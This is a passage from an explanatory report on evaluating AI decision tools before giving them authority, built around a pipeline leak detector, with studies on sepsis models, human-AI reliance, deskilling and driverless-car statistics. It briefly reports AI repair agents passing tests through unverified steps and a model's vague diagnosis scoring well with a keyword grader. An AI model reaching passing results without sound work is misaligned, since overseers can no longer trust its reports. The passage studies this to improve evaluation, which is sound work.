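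*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in other tests of this first version. Some of the spread may come from whether evaluators score every prediction separately or take one figure for each patient, such as the highest score during the stay. With the second method, the model has many more chances to produce a high score for a patient who stays three weeks than for one who stays a day.

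In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system trains on its own data and which does better than the first. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published in 2026, covered 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but staff received a great many alerts, few of them correct.

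The score still depends on what counts as sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version silently on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts and compared the same predictions with three official definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Cases | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
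| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

They also repeated Kamran and colleagues' test. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC didn't fall when they kept only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics. But their version of Sepsis-3 uses a culture or antibiotics to fix the time when sepsis began, so the doctors' own decision is built into the ground truth, which makes the result less reassuring. Keeping only predictions made before the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, lowered the AUROC to 0.75. The second version does seem to detect some cases before doctors act on them, but a fair part of its score comes from predictions made after they have acted.

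The official time of sepsis onset may be later than the time treatment should start. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset given by Sepsis-3. A warning four hours before that onset would count as early in a trial, but it would come three hours after the clinicians' average treatment time.

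### Off-policy evaluation

If a tool recommends actions, the company also needs to know what would have happened if staff had followed its recommendations. Off-policy evaluation estimates this from a log of past decisions, which staff made using their own policy (rule for choosing actions) rather than the AI's. *AI as an intervention* recommends this method for choosing between models before an expensive live trial.

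The simplest version uses *inverse-propensity weighting*. The propensity is the probability that staff would take a certain action in a certain situation. The estimate is

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[a_i=\pi(x_i)]}{p(a_i\mid x_i)}\,r_i$$

where *n* is the number of past cases. In case *i*, $x_i$ is the situation, $a_i$ is what staff did, $\pi(x_i)$ is what the AI would have done, $p(a_i\mid x_i)$ is the propensity and $r_i$ is the result. The top of the fraction is 1 if staff did what the AI would have done, and 0 otherwise, so only matching cases count. Dividing by the propensity gives more weight to actions that staff rarely took in that situation. The audit used the same principle when it counted one leak as ten.

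Suppose the AI would lower the pressure after every alarm. The result is 1 if no spill follows and 0 if one does. The log holds 200 past alarms:

| Type of alarm | Alarms | Staff lowered the pressure | No spill followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two sensors agree | 100 | 80 | 56 |
| One sensor only | 100 | 10 | 9 |

Staff lowered the pressure 90 times and avoided a spill in 65 of those cases, or 72%. That average mostly reflects two-sensor alarms, because staff lowered the pressure for those far more often, whereas the AI would treat both types alike. Weighting the results to correct for this gives an estimate of (56/0.8 + 9/0.1)/200, or 80%. This estimate is sensitive to single outcomes, and would have dropped to 75% if one of the nine good results in the bottom row had been a spill.

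Suppose that staff had never lowered the pressure after a one-sensor alarm. The propensity would be zero, and the log would contain no matching cases. Applying the formula to the remaining cases gives 35%, as if every one-sensor alarm had ended in a spill. An analyst could assume that one-sensor alarms respond like two-sensor ones, but the result would then come from that assumption rather than from the log. Logs contain few examples of actions that staff avoid, so this is a serious limitation when deciding whether to give a system authority.

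The method also assumes that the log contains everything that influenced both the staff's choice and the result. If operators tended to lower the pressure when a farmer had phoned to report a smell of oil, and nobody logged the calls, those cases were worse than the log shows and the estimate will be too pessimistic. *AI as an intervention* warns that such assumptions may not hold in practice and that evaluators should check how much the estimate depends on them.

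Matching past cases become rarer as the sequence of actions gets longer, because the propensities multiply. If staff would have made the AI's choice half the time at each of ten steps, only about one past case in a thousand matches it at every step. Where two actions are equally safe, the company can fill some of the gaps by letting staff choose between them at random and recording the probability of each choice. It needs a test rig to try actions that may rupture the pipe.

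### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A system can also be right by luck, or for a reason that will not hold next time, as the kidney model was on its stored scans. Evaluators can sometimes detect this by checking how the system reached its answer.

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for cloud service failures in *OpenRCA 2.0*. They started with planted faults and traced each one step by step to the symptom it caused, so they could label the whole path as well as its starting point. They tested 11 language models on 500 cases. Besides the averages of 76.0% for naming a correct service and 20.7% for finding every cause, they report that the models connected a correct service to the symptom by a verified causal path in an average of 61.5% of cases. About one in five of the correct service names therefore lacked a sound explanation.

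Lu and colleagues, whose team overlaps with that one, found a similar gap in 5,000 attempts at diagnosis by AI agents. They scored the links in each agent's account of how the fault had spread, with 1 as a perfect score. An agent that reports three links, two of them correct, when the true path has three would score 0.67. No set-up averaged above 0.67, even on cases where it had named the right service. Giving one agent a stronger language model raised its correct answers from 79.2% to 90.0% but barely changed its link score on the cases it got right (0.66 and 0.67).

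These path scores have limits. They measure the agents' explanations and only indirectly their investigations, because the agents in that study wrote their accounts at the end and did not have to verify every link. And human engineers often repair a fault without reconstructing its whole path.

AI agents that repair software show similar behaviour. *DataTrace* (2026) cites an analysis, AgentLens, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the attempts that passed the tests, depending on the model, reached a correct repair through chaotic or unverified steps. The models ranked differently by pass rate than by the quality of their process.

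Looking at a system's reasoning also helps developers fix it. Lu and colleagues found that one agent had treated silence or missing data as a sign of health in 30% to 44% of its failed attempts, depending on the language model. On the pipeline, that would mean trusting a stuck sensor because its reading never moves. An add-on that targeted this and other recurring errors raised the share of correct diagnoses by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in the set-ups they tested.

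Comparing an explanation's wording with a reference answer is a poor way to grade it. In an example from *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a model blamed a file upload failure on a general problem with a "backend service, API, or database", when the real cause was a configuration change in the equipment that distributes traffic between servers. The answer still received high scores because it shared words such as "file upload" and "users" with the reference. It is better to check each claim against the data. If the pipeline tool reports a leak on the grounds that the flow at two stations diverged before a pump started, the reviewer can look up both flow readings and the pump's start time.

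## Advisory mode: testing the people and the system together

The methods described so far test the tool by itself. In advisory mode, what happens to the pipe also depends on how staff respond to the tool's recommendations, so the company has to test the tool and the staff together.

### Why the acceptance rate is misleading

A recommendation can be right or wrong, and staff can accept or reject it:

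| | Staff accept it | Staff reject it |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Right action | Under-reliance: staff discard good advice |
| The advice is wrong | Over-reliance: staff carry out a mistake | Staff catch the mistake |

The easiest figure to collect is the acceptance rate, the share of recommendations that staff follow, or its complement, the override rate. Either one mixes good reliance with bad. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, each a choice between two actions, and 900 of them are right. Three control rooms each reject 100:

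| Control room | Which recommendations staff reject | Right actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | The 100 wrong ones | 1,000 |
| B | 100 at random (90 right, 10 wrong) | 820 |
| C | 100 right ones | 800 |

All three rooms have an acceptance rate of 90%. Following every recommendation would have produced 900 right actions, so the staff in rooms B and C did more harm than good by rejecting some of them. A rising acceptance rate is just as ambiguous, since the tool may have improved or staff may have stopped reading its recommendations.

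Operators can also accept advice without relying on it. For example, an operator who would have sent a crew anyway is not influenced by the tool's recommendation to send one. To measure influence, evaluators need to know what the operator thought before seeing the recommendation.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected this information from 46 skin doctors. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language-model assistant that cites medical sources, and could change their mind. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The two most useful figures come from the cases where only one side was right at first:

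- In 171 decisions the doctor was wrong and CORA was right. Doctors switched to the right answer in 110 of them, or 64.3%.
- In 48 decisions the doctor was right and CORA was wrong. Doctors kept their own answer in 31 of them, or 64.6%.

Ideally both figures would be 100%. A doctor who always deferred to CORA would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and a doctor who never changed an answer would score the reverse.

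When doctors were right and CORA's advice was wrong, they changed to a wrong answer more than a third of the time. These changes made up only 23 of all 736 decisions, or 3%, mainly because CORA seldom contradicted a doctor who was right.

### One system in three phases

In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested one system on stored data, then in a silent trial, and then with staff. The system looks for reactions to immune checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs. Up to 40% of patients have such a reaction, and hospital staff often have to find the evidence by reading clinical notes. The system uses several language-model steps to detect six kinds of reaction, including inflammation of the lungs and heart muscle. It records whether each reaction is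 current or past, how severe it is (the grade), whether the clinician blamed the drug (the attribution) and how certain the clinician was.

| Phase | Material | Who used or checked the output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | 263 notes kept for testing | Evaluators | F1 of 0.92 for detecting current reactions and 0.66 for their exact grade |
| Silent trial, May to July 2025 | 884 new notes | Evaluators | F1 of 0.72 for current and 0.79 for past reactions, with grade, attribution and certainty combined |
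| Randomised crossover | 20 stored notes | 17 research staff | Faster work and much higher agreement, but no significant change in overall grade accuracy |

F1 combines precision (the share of reports that are correct) with recall (the share of real events that the system finds):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. The pipeline tool has a precision of 19% and a recall of 95%, so its F1 is only 0.32. Gallifant and colleagues average the F1 for "present" with the F1 for "absent", which gives a higher score when events are rare.

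The scores in the first two rows, 0.92 and 0.72, are not directly comparable because they cover different labels. The first covers only whether a note describes a current reaction, whereas the second also covers attribution and certainty. Attribution alone allows a closer comparison, with an F1 of 0.92 for current and 0.94 for past reactions on the stored notes, and 0.77 in the silent trial. Some decline therefore seems likely, and Gallifant and colleagues blame newer record templates and a wider range of cases. Part of the gap could also come from the ground truth, because a single research assistant marked all but the first 102 of the new notes.

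In the third phase, 16 research coordinators and one nurse each reviewed ten notes with the system's help and ten without it. A computer randomly assigned the order and the set of notes for each condition. With help, the median time per note fell 43.5%, from 428 seconds to 242. The estimated reduction was 2.71 minutes (95% interval 1.53 to 3.89) in a statistical model that accounted for repeated measurements of the same person.

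The accuracy results depend on the measure. A note counted as a complete match if all six current grades agreed with the reference. With help, the share of complete matches rose from 19.4% to 25.9%, an odds ratio of 1.45. (The odds are matches divided by failures, so a ratio of 1 would mean no effect.) The 95% interval ran from 1.01 to 2.08, which only just excludes no effect. When the team scored each grade separately and included past reactions, accuracy rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, which was not statistically significant. Eight people did better with help, six did worse and two did equally well. Accuracy on attribution improved clearly, from 86.4% to 92.8%.

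Two features of the design probably make the system look more helpful than it is. Staff without help worked in a spreadsheet, while those with help had a purpose-built screen that filled in suggested labels and highlighted the supporting text, so some of the time saved may be due to the screen. The notes also came from the archive used in the first phase, and staff would see more wrong suggestions on live notes, where the system seems to do worse.

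### Better judgement or shared reliance?

The largest change in the crossover was in agreement among the reviewers. The team measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For current grades, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other.

Agreement may have risen because the highlighted text led everyone to the relevant sentence, which would also improve judgement. The gain in attribution accuracy supports this reading. Alternatively, reviewers may have kept the labels that the system had filled in, which would raise agreement even if the labels were wrong. Grade accuracy barely changed while agreement on grades rose steeply, so copying probably explains a good part of the rise for grades. Gallifant and colleagues also suspect that reviewers anchored on the suggestions, but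 they say that their study could not separate greater consistency from complacency.

The difference matters when an organisation uses a second reviewer as a safeguard. If two people each miss 10% of reactions independently, they both miss the same one only 1% of the time. If both start from the same draft and trust it, they could both miss everything the draft leaves out. Evaluators could test for this by counting how many reviewers gave the same wrong answer as the system on the labels it got wrong.

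### Whether the pair beats either one alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, a person and an AI system together did better than people alone (Hedges' *g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Hedges' *g* is the gap between two average results divided by the spread of individual results.

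The outcome depended heavily on which side was stronger. Where people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). They illustrate the pattern with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same kind of screen for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
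| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when an AI's advice about it is wrong. Someone who can't recognise a fake review, for example, has little basis for overruling a program that can. If this is right, staff become less able to correct a system as it becomes better at the task than they are.

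These experiments predate most work with language models, but later trials in medicine suggest the same thing. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned doctors to use either their usual resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. According to Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, the doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a newer trial by Everett and colleagues, which compared showing doctors the AI's opinion before they formed their own with showing it afterwards. Doctors did better under both arrangements than with conventional resources, but neither arrangement was clearly better than the AI alone.

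Most of these trials used written cases, which leave out much of what a doctor learns from a patient in the room, so the trials probably understate what people contribute in real work. A control-room operator, for example, may know that a contractor is digging near the pipe when the tool has no record of it.

### Automation bias

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias produces errors of commission, where staff follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss what the tool did not report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers found both kinds of error in aviation and monitoring tasks with older automation. On the pipeline, errors of omission are more dangerous because an operator may stop looking at the pressure readings.

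In a mammography experiment that Sánchez describes, Dratsch and colleagues gave radiologists suggested ratings, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly, so experience helped but still left them far from fully protected. The gap between each pair of figures includes any help from the right suggestions, so it overstates the harm from the wrong ones.

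*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a milder effect among pathology experts, who estimated whether a tissue sample fell above or below a 25% threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments with AI advice, they moved to the AI's side of the threshold. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and created 38. The "automation bias rate" of 7% is 38 divided by all 560 assessments, including those where the advice was right, so it has the same weakness as the 3% in the skin study. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it appeared to make them larger.

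Training people about AI does not seem to be enough to keep its errors from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that gave some doctors advice containing errors and others error-free advice. Sánchez reports that the errors misled doctors even though they had been taught about AI.

Showing evidence for advice can increase over-reliance on it. In the skin study, doctors who thought none of CORA's sources supported its wrong answer kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues did not assign this impression at random, and a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may read its sources more generously. Even so, a citation clearly does not guarantee a careful check. *Trusting the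 Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than doing the task alone. The pipeline tool would do better to show the two conflicting flow readings than to write a fluent paragraph about them.

Evidence from ordinary work is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in clinics where some doctors received an AI assessment before seeing the patient. A classifier could hardly distinguish their notes from those of other doctors, which is evidence against wholesale copying. But the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the assessments, and the comparison did not separately examine cases where an assessment was wrong.

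### Loss of skill

Staff may also become worse at working without the tool. This matters for a pipeline company that expects its control room staff to take over when the tool fails.

The best-known evidence is a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues examined four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find polyps during colonoscopy. Zhou (2025) explains in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study looked only at examinations done without AI, in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

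A fall of six percentage points is large enough to take seriously, but the study was observational and cannot show that AI caused it. Zhou points out that the two groups of patients differed and that the study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España (2025) adds that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been busier.

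Later work has not found the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had AI, while they used it and after its removal. The figures are the shares of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
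|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports that detection without AI did not decline either in a three-year Japanese study of 4,712 patients.

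The Norwegian design is stronger than the Polish one because it was prospective and compared each doctor with their own earlier work. It would still have missed a loss confined to the smallest polyps, because its measure excludes nearly all adenomas of 5 mm or less. Those adenomas accounted for part of the benefit of AI in one randomised trial that Sánchez describes. Three of the inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. A lasting loss of skill within months looks possible but unproven. None of these studies covers people who have relied on AI for most of their careers.

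The pipeline company can measure this in its own staff. It could test each operator on simulated leaks without advice before introducing the tool, then repeat the test with similar leaks every few months afterward.

### How to measure reliance

The simplest design is to record each person's judgement before showing them the advice, as the skin and pathology studies did. The operator notes "leak" or "no leak", sees the tool's recommendation, and then decides. This shows who changed their mind and whether the change was an improvement. It also alters the behaviour being measured, because people who commit to a judgement first rely less on the advice. If the company intends to drop this step in routine use, its trial will probably underestimate over-reliance. Keeping the step would be safer when operators have time for it, but they may not when a pipe has ruptured.

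Randomised display tests whether the operation as a whole does better with the tool. The company could switch the advice on for randomly chosen shifts, leave it off for the others, and compare the outcomes. The screen should state when the advice is off, or operators will take the absence of a warning as an all-clear. As in a silent trial, the company would learn about false alarms long before it learned about missed leaks.

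The MASAI mammography trial in Sweden shows what this design can achieve with enough participants. According to Sánchez, investigators randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and AI support reduced the readers' workload by 44%. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds, many of which a reader might have missed, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. These results are much better evidence of how radiologists and the AI perform together than any score for the software alone.

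If operators lose skill through using the tool, they will do worse on the unaided shifts used for comparison, and the tool will appear more helpful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility for earlier colonoscopy trials, though Zhou considers it hard to support without a closer look at how each trial was designed. Comparing the unaided shifts with records from before the tool was introduced would help detect this loss of skill.

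If the tool is good, neither design produces many cases of wrong advice. Evaluators can create them by planting errors, as in the trials with doctors and radiologists. Airport security software already does something similar. It projects images of guns, knives or bombs into X-ray pictures of real luggage, and tells the screener about the test once they have responded or let the bag pass. Airports use these images to test whether screeners notice a threat, whereas the pipeline company would test whether its operators notice that the tool is wrong. Both need planted cases because real ones would be too rare to measure how often people catch them.

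A fair test with planted errors has several requirements:

- The errors should resemble those the tool really makes. If it confuses pump starts with leaks, planting absurd warnings about a closed line would make staff look more careful than they are.
- Some should be omissions. The company could feed a simulated leak to the operator's screen and suppress the tool's alarm.
- No planted error should reach the equipment. A separate check has to intercept the command, and the screen should then reveal the test at once. The trial must never hide a real leak.
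- Staff should know that tests occur but not when. Frequent planting makes people more suspicious than they would be in ordinary work, so the measured catch rate is likely to be on the high side.
- Evaluators must label the planted cases in the log, so that nobody later counts them as the tool's own mistakes or uses them to retrain it.

### A worked example with 50 planted errors

Suppose the company plants 50 errors over several months and staff catch 35 of them, or 70%. The 95% interval runs from 56% to 81%.

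The pipeline tool is wrong about roughly 2% of events (40 false alarms and half a missed leak in a month of 2,000). If staff catch 70% of real errors too, 30% get through:

$$0.02 \times (1 - 0.70) = 0.006$$

So 0.6% of events, or 12 a month, end in a wrong action. Without the staff, it would be 2%, or 40 a month. Replacing the 70% with the ends of its interval changes the 0.6% to between about 0.4% and 0.9%.

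The overall catch rate can hide a dangerous weakness. Suppose 40 of the planted errors were false alarms, of which staff caught 34, and ten were suppressed alarms for simulated leaks, of which they caught one. The total is still 35 out of 50, but staff caught 85% of the false alarms and only 10% of the suppressed ones. The company would have good protection against needless shutdowns and almost none against the error that could kill people. It should report the two rates separately and plant more suppressed alarms.

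The calculation also assumes that staff never reject right advice. The tool is right about 98% of events, so even a small rate of mistaken rejection adds up:

| Share of right advice that staff reject | Tool's errors that get through | Errors that staff add | Total wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60% | 0% | 0.60% |
| 1% | 0.60% | 0.98% | 1.58% |
| 2% | 0.60% | 1.96% | 2.56% |

In the last row, the pair does worse than the tool alone, although the staff still catch most of its mistakes. This is one way to produce the pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found with stronger AI. The pair and the tool alone break even at a rejection rate of about 1.4%. Planted errors cannot measure the rejection rate, so the company also needs to check what happened after staff rejected advice. The total also counts all errors equally, but a control room that wrongly sends out twenty crews and prevents one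 rupture may still be well worth having.

### Why neither record can replace the other

A safe period in advisory mode does not show that the tool would be safe alone, because the record of final actions does not show how many of the tool's errors staff caught. Suppose the advisory trial ends with wrong actions in 0.6% of events. The tool could have been wrong 2% of the time, with staff catching 70% of its errors, or wrong 0.6% of the time, with staff approving everything. Letting the tool act alone would more than triple the rate of wrong actions in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second.

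Staff also do work that isn't recorded as a rejection of the tool's advice. An operator may recognise a stuck sensor and replace it before the tool reads it again, or wait for a pump to settle before asking for advice. Once nobody does these things, the tool will have to handle situations that staff used to keep away from it.

Good performance by a system on its own also doesn't guarantee that it will be safe when people use it. GPT-4 scored 92% on written cases, but the doctors who used it did not do as well. A pipeline tool that performed very well in a silent trial could still lead operators to stop watching the gauges, or raise so many false alarms that they dismiss the real ones. The law sometimes requires a person to make the final decision, but that alone does not prevent either problem.

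The company therefore needs to log the tool's recommendations before staff respond, and score them separately from the actions staff finally take. Comparing the two shows which errors staff correct and which they introduce. Before letting the tool act alone, the company has to decide what will catch the errors that staff have been correcting.

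## How much evidence is enough: the statistics

Before a trial starts, the pipeline company can calculate how many leaks it will need to see. The number depends on how low a miss rate it wants to show and how large a risk of error it will accept.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the company will let the tool close valves only if it misses fewer than 1% of leaks. Call this limit *p*. A tool with a miss rate of exactly *p* would catch *n* leaks in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. The company wants such a tool to have little chance of a clean record. If it accepts a probability α of approving the tool by luck, it needs

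$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.01 and α = 0.05, *n* is 299. The company would have to see 299 real leaks without one miss, which would take about 30 months at ten leaks a month.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* is roughly 3/*p*. Conversely, after *n* leaks with no misses, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*.

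*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that 95% confidence means a system worse than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of a clean record in the test. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the system meets the limit.

The company can also plan to tolerate a few misses, at the price of a longer trial:

| Misses allowed | Leaks needed | Months at ten a month |
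|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 30 |
| 1 | 473 | 47 |
| 2 | 628 | 63 |
| 3 | 773 | 77 |

It has to choose a row before the trial. If it plans for 299 leaks, sees one miss and then extends the trial to 473 leaks, a tool that misses 1% of leaks has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

A test that allows no misses often fails good tools. A tool that misses 0.5% of leaks, half the limit, would pass a test of 299 leaks only 22% of the time. It would pass 46% of the time if the test used 773 leaks and allowed three misses. The tool in the running example misses 5% of leaks, so it would miss about 15 of the 299. More data will not help this tool pass, and the company would have to improve it or make a weaker claim.

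### Rare events and false alarms

One month brings 1,990 harmless events but only ten leaks. The harmless events are enough to estimate the 2% false-alarm rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But even if the tool catches all ten leaks, the company can claim only that the tool misses fewer than 26% of leaks.

The rarity of leaks is also the reason why fewer than ten of the tool's 49 or so monthly alarms are real. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

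$$\frac{s\,\pi}{s\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}$$

where *s* is the detection rate (95%), *f* is the false-alarm rate (2%) and π is the share of events that are leaks. The same tool gives very different results as π changes:

| Where the tool runs | Leaks per 2,000 events | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Test set with many extra leaks | 200 | 84% |
| The whole pipeline | 10 | 19% |
| A quiet section | 1 | 2% |

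A developer who adds leaks to a test set because real ones are scarce can honestly report the figure in the top row. The company should ignore that figure and recalculate it with its own share of leaks. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.5%. A stricter cut-off could achieve that, but the tool would probably miss more leaks.

### Failures too rare to test for

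Some safety requirements are far stricter than a 1% miss rate. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*p* shortcut, showing that a system meets this limit would take three billion failure-free hours.

Butler and Finelli of NASA worked through a similar case in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. A single failure would also give only a rough estimate of the rate.

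Faster testing helps if a system normally receives few inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test took a tenth of a second, testers would need 16 days to cover a system that receives one input a month. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs a second and has little spare capacity, so testers cannot speed up its testing much.

Developers can also repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. For one program, the trend met the target only after 23 faults were removed, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing finds the frequent faults early, and removing one of the rare faults that remain makes little difference. In one command and control system they examined, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times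 the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

They also give a simple rule for a system that has run without failure for a time $t_0$, when nothing else is known about it:

$$P(\text{no failure in the next } t) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

If *t* equals $t_0$, the probability is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving another 1,000.

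One response is to limit the reliability anyone may claim for software. Littlewood and Strigini report that under British nuclear guidelines, assessors could not assume a failure probability below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. The pipeline company would need about 30,000 leaks, or 250 years of live operation, to show even that figure. It would have to create most of the cases on a test rig and fit protection that does not depend on the tool.

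*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applied the zero-failure rule to driverless cars. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

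Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. It would require about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million injury-free miles would show that a fleet matches the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate their cars' safety before release by test-driving alone.

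*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the estimates of billions of miles because they rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. This is a fair objection to the 8.8 billion figure if someone applies the method to only a few deaths, but it does not affect the 275 million figure, which comes from the zero-failure rule.

### What driverless miles now support

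Driverless fleets have since covered much of this distance, though they did it in commercial service and not in tests before release. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its figures for crashes per million miles are:

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
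| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The bottom row is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Three is a small number, but even the upper end of its 95% range, about nine, is far below 58.

The newest peer-reviewed comparison covers fewer miles, 56.7 million. It is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. They found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo uses their methods for its newer figures.

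The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that in about 50 million driverless miles, the cars had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. That is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places.

Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars, so automatic emergency braking may explain most of the gap. Insurance claims partly address this objection. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest models.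 Waymo collaborated on that comparison, but insurance claims are a different kind of record from crash reports.

Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on surface streets in the cities studied. The size of the reduction is less certain. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint covering several operators, found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers, and so nobody inside to injure. Among the crashes Jang compared, 28% of the driverless ones injured somebody, versus 66% for human drivers. Counting only driverless cars with passengers raised the 28% to 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap.

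The miles do not yet support several broader claims:

- *A lower death rate.* The 271.3 million miles were not free of deaths. Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one from September 2025, in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell, and died after another car hit him or her. The human death rate also counts deaths regardless of fault. Even if this was the only one, a single death raises the 275 million miles to about 435 million.
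- *Safety on other roads.* Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, and its cities in the comparison have little snow.
- *Safety of other fleets.* IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage.
- *Safety in every city.* Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than they are would have none 15% of the time.
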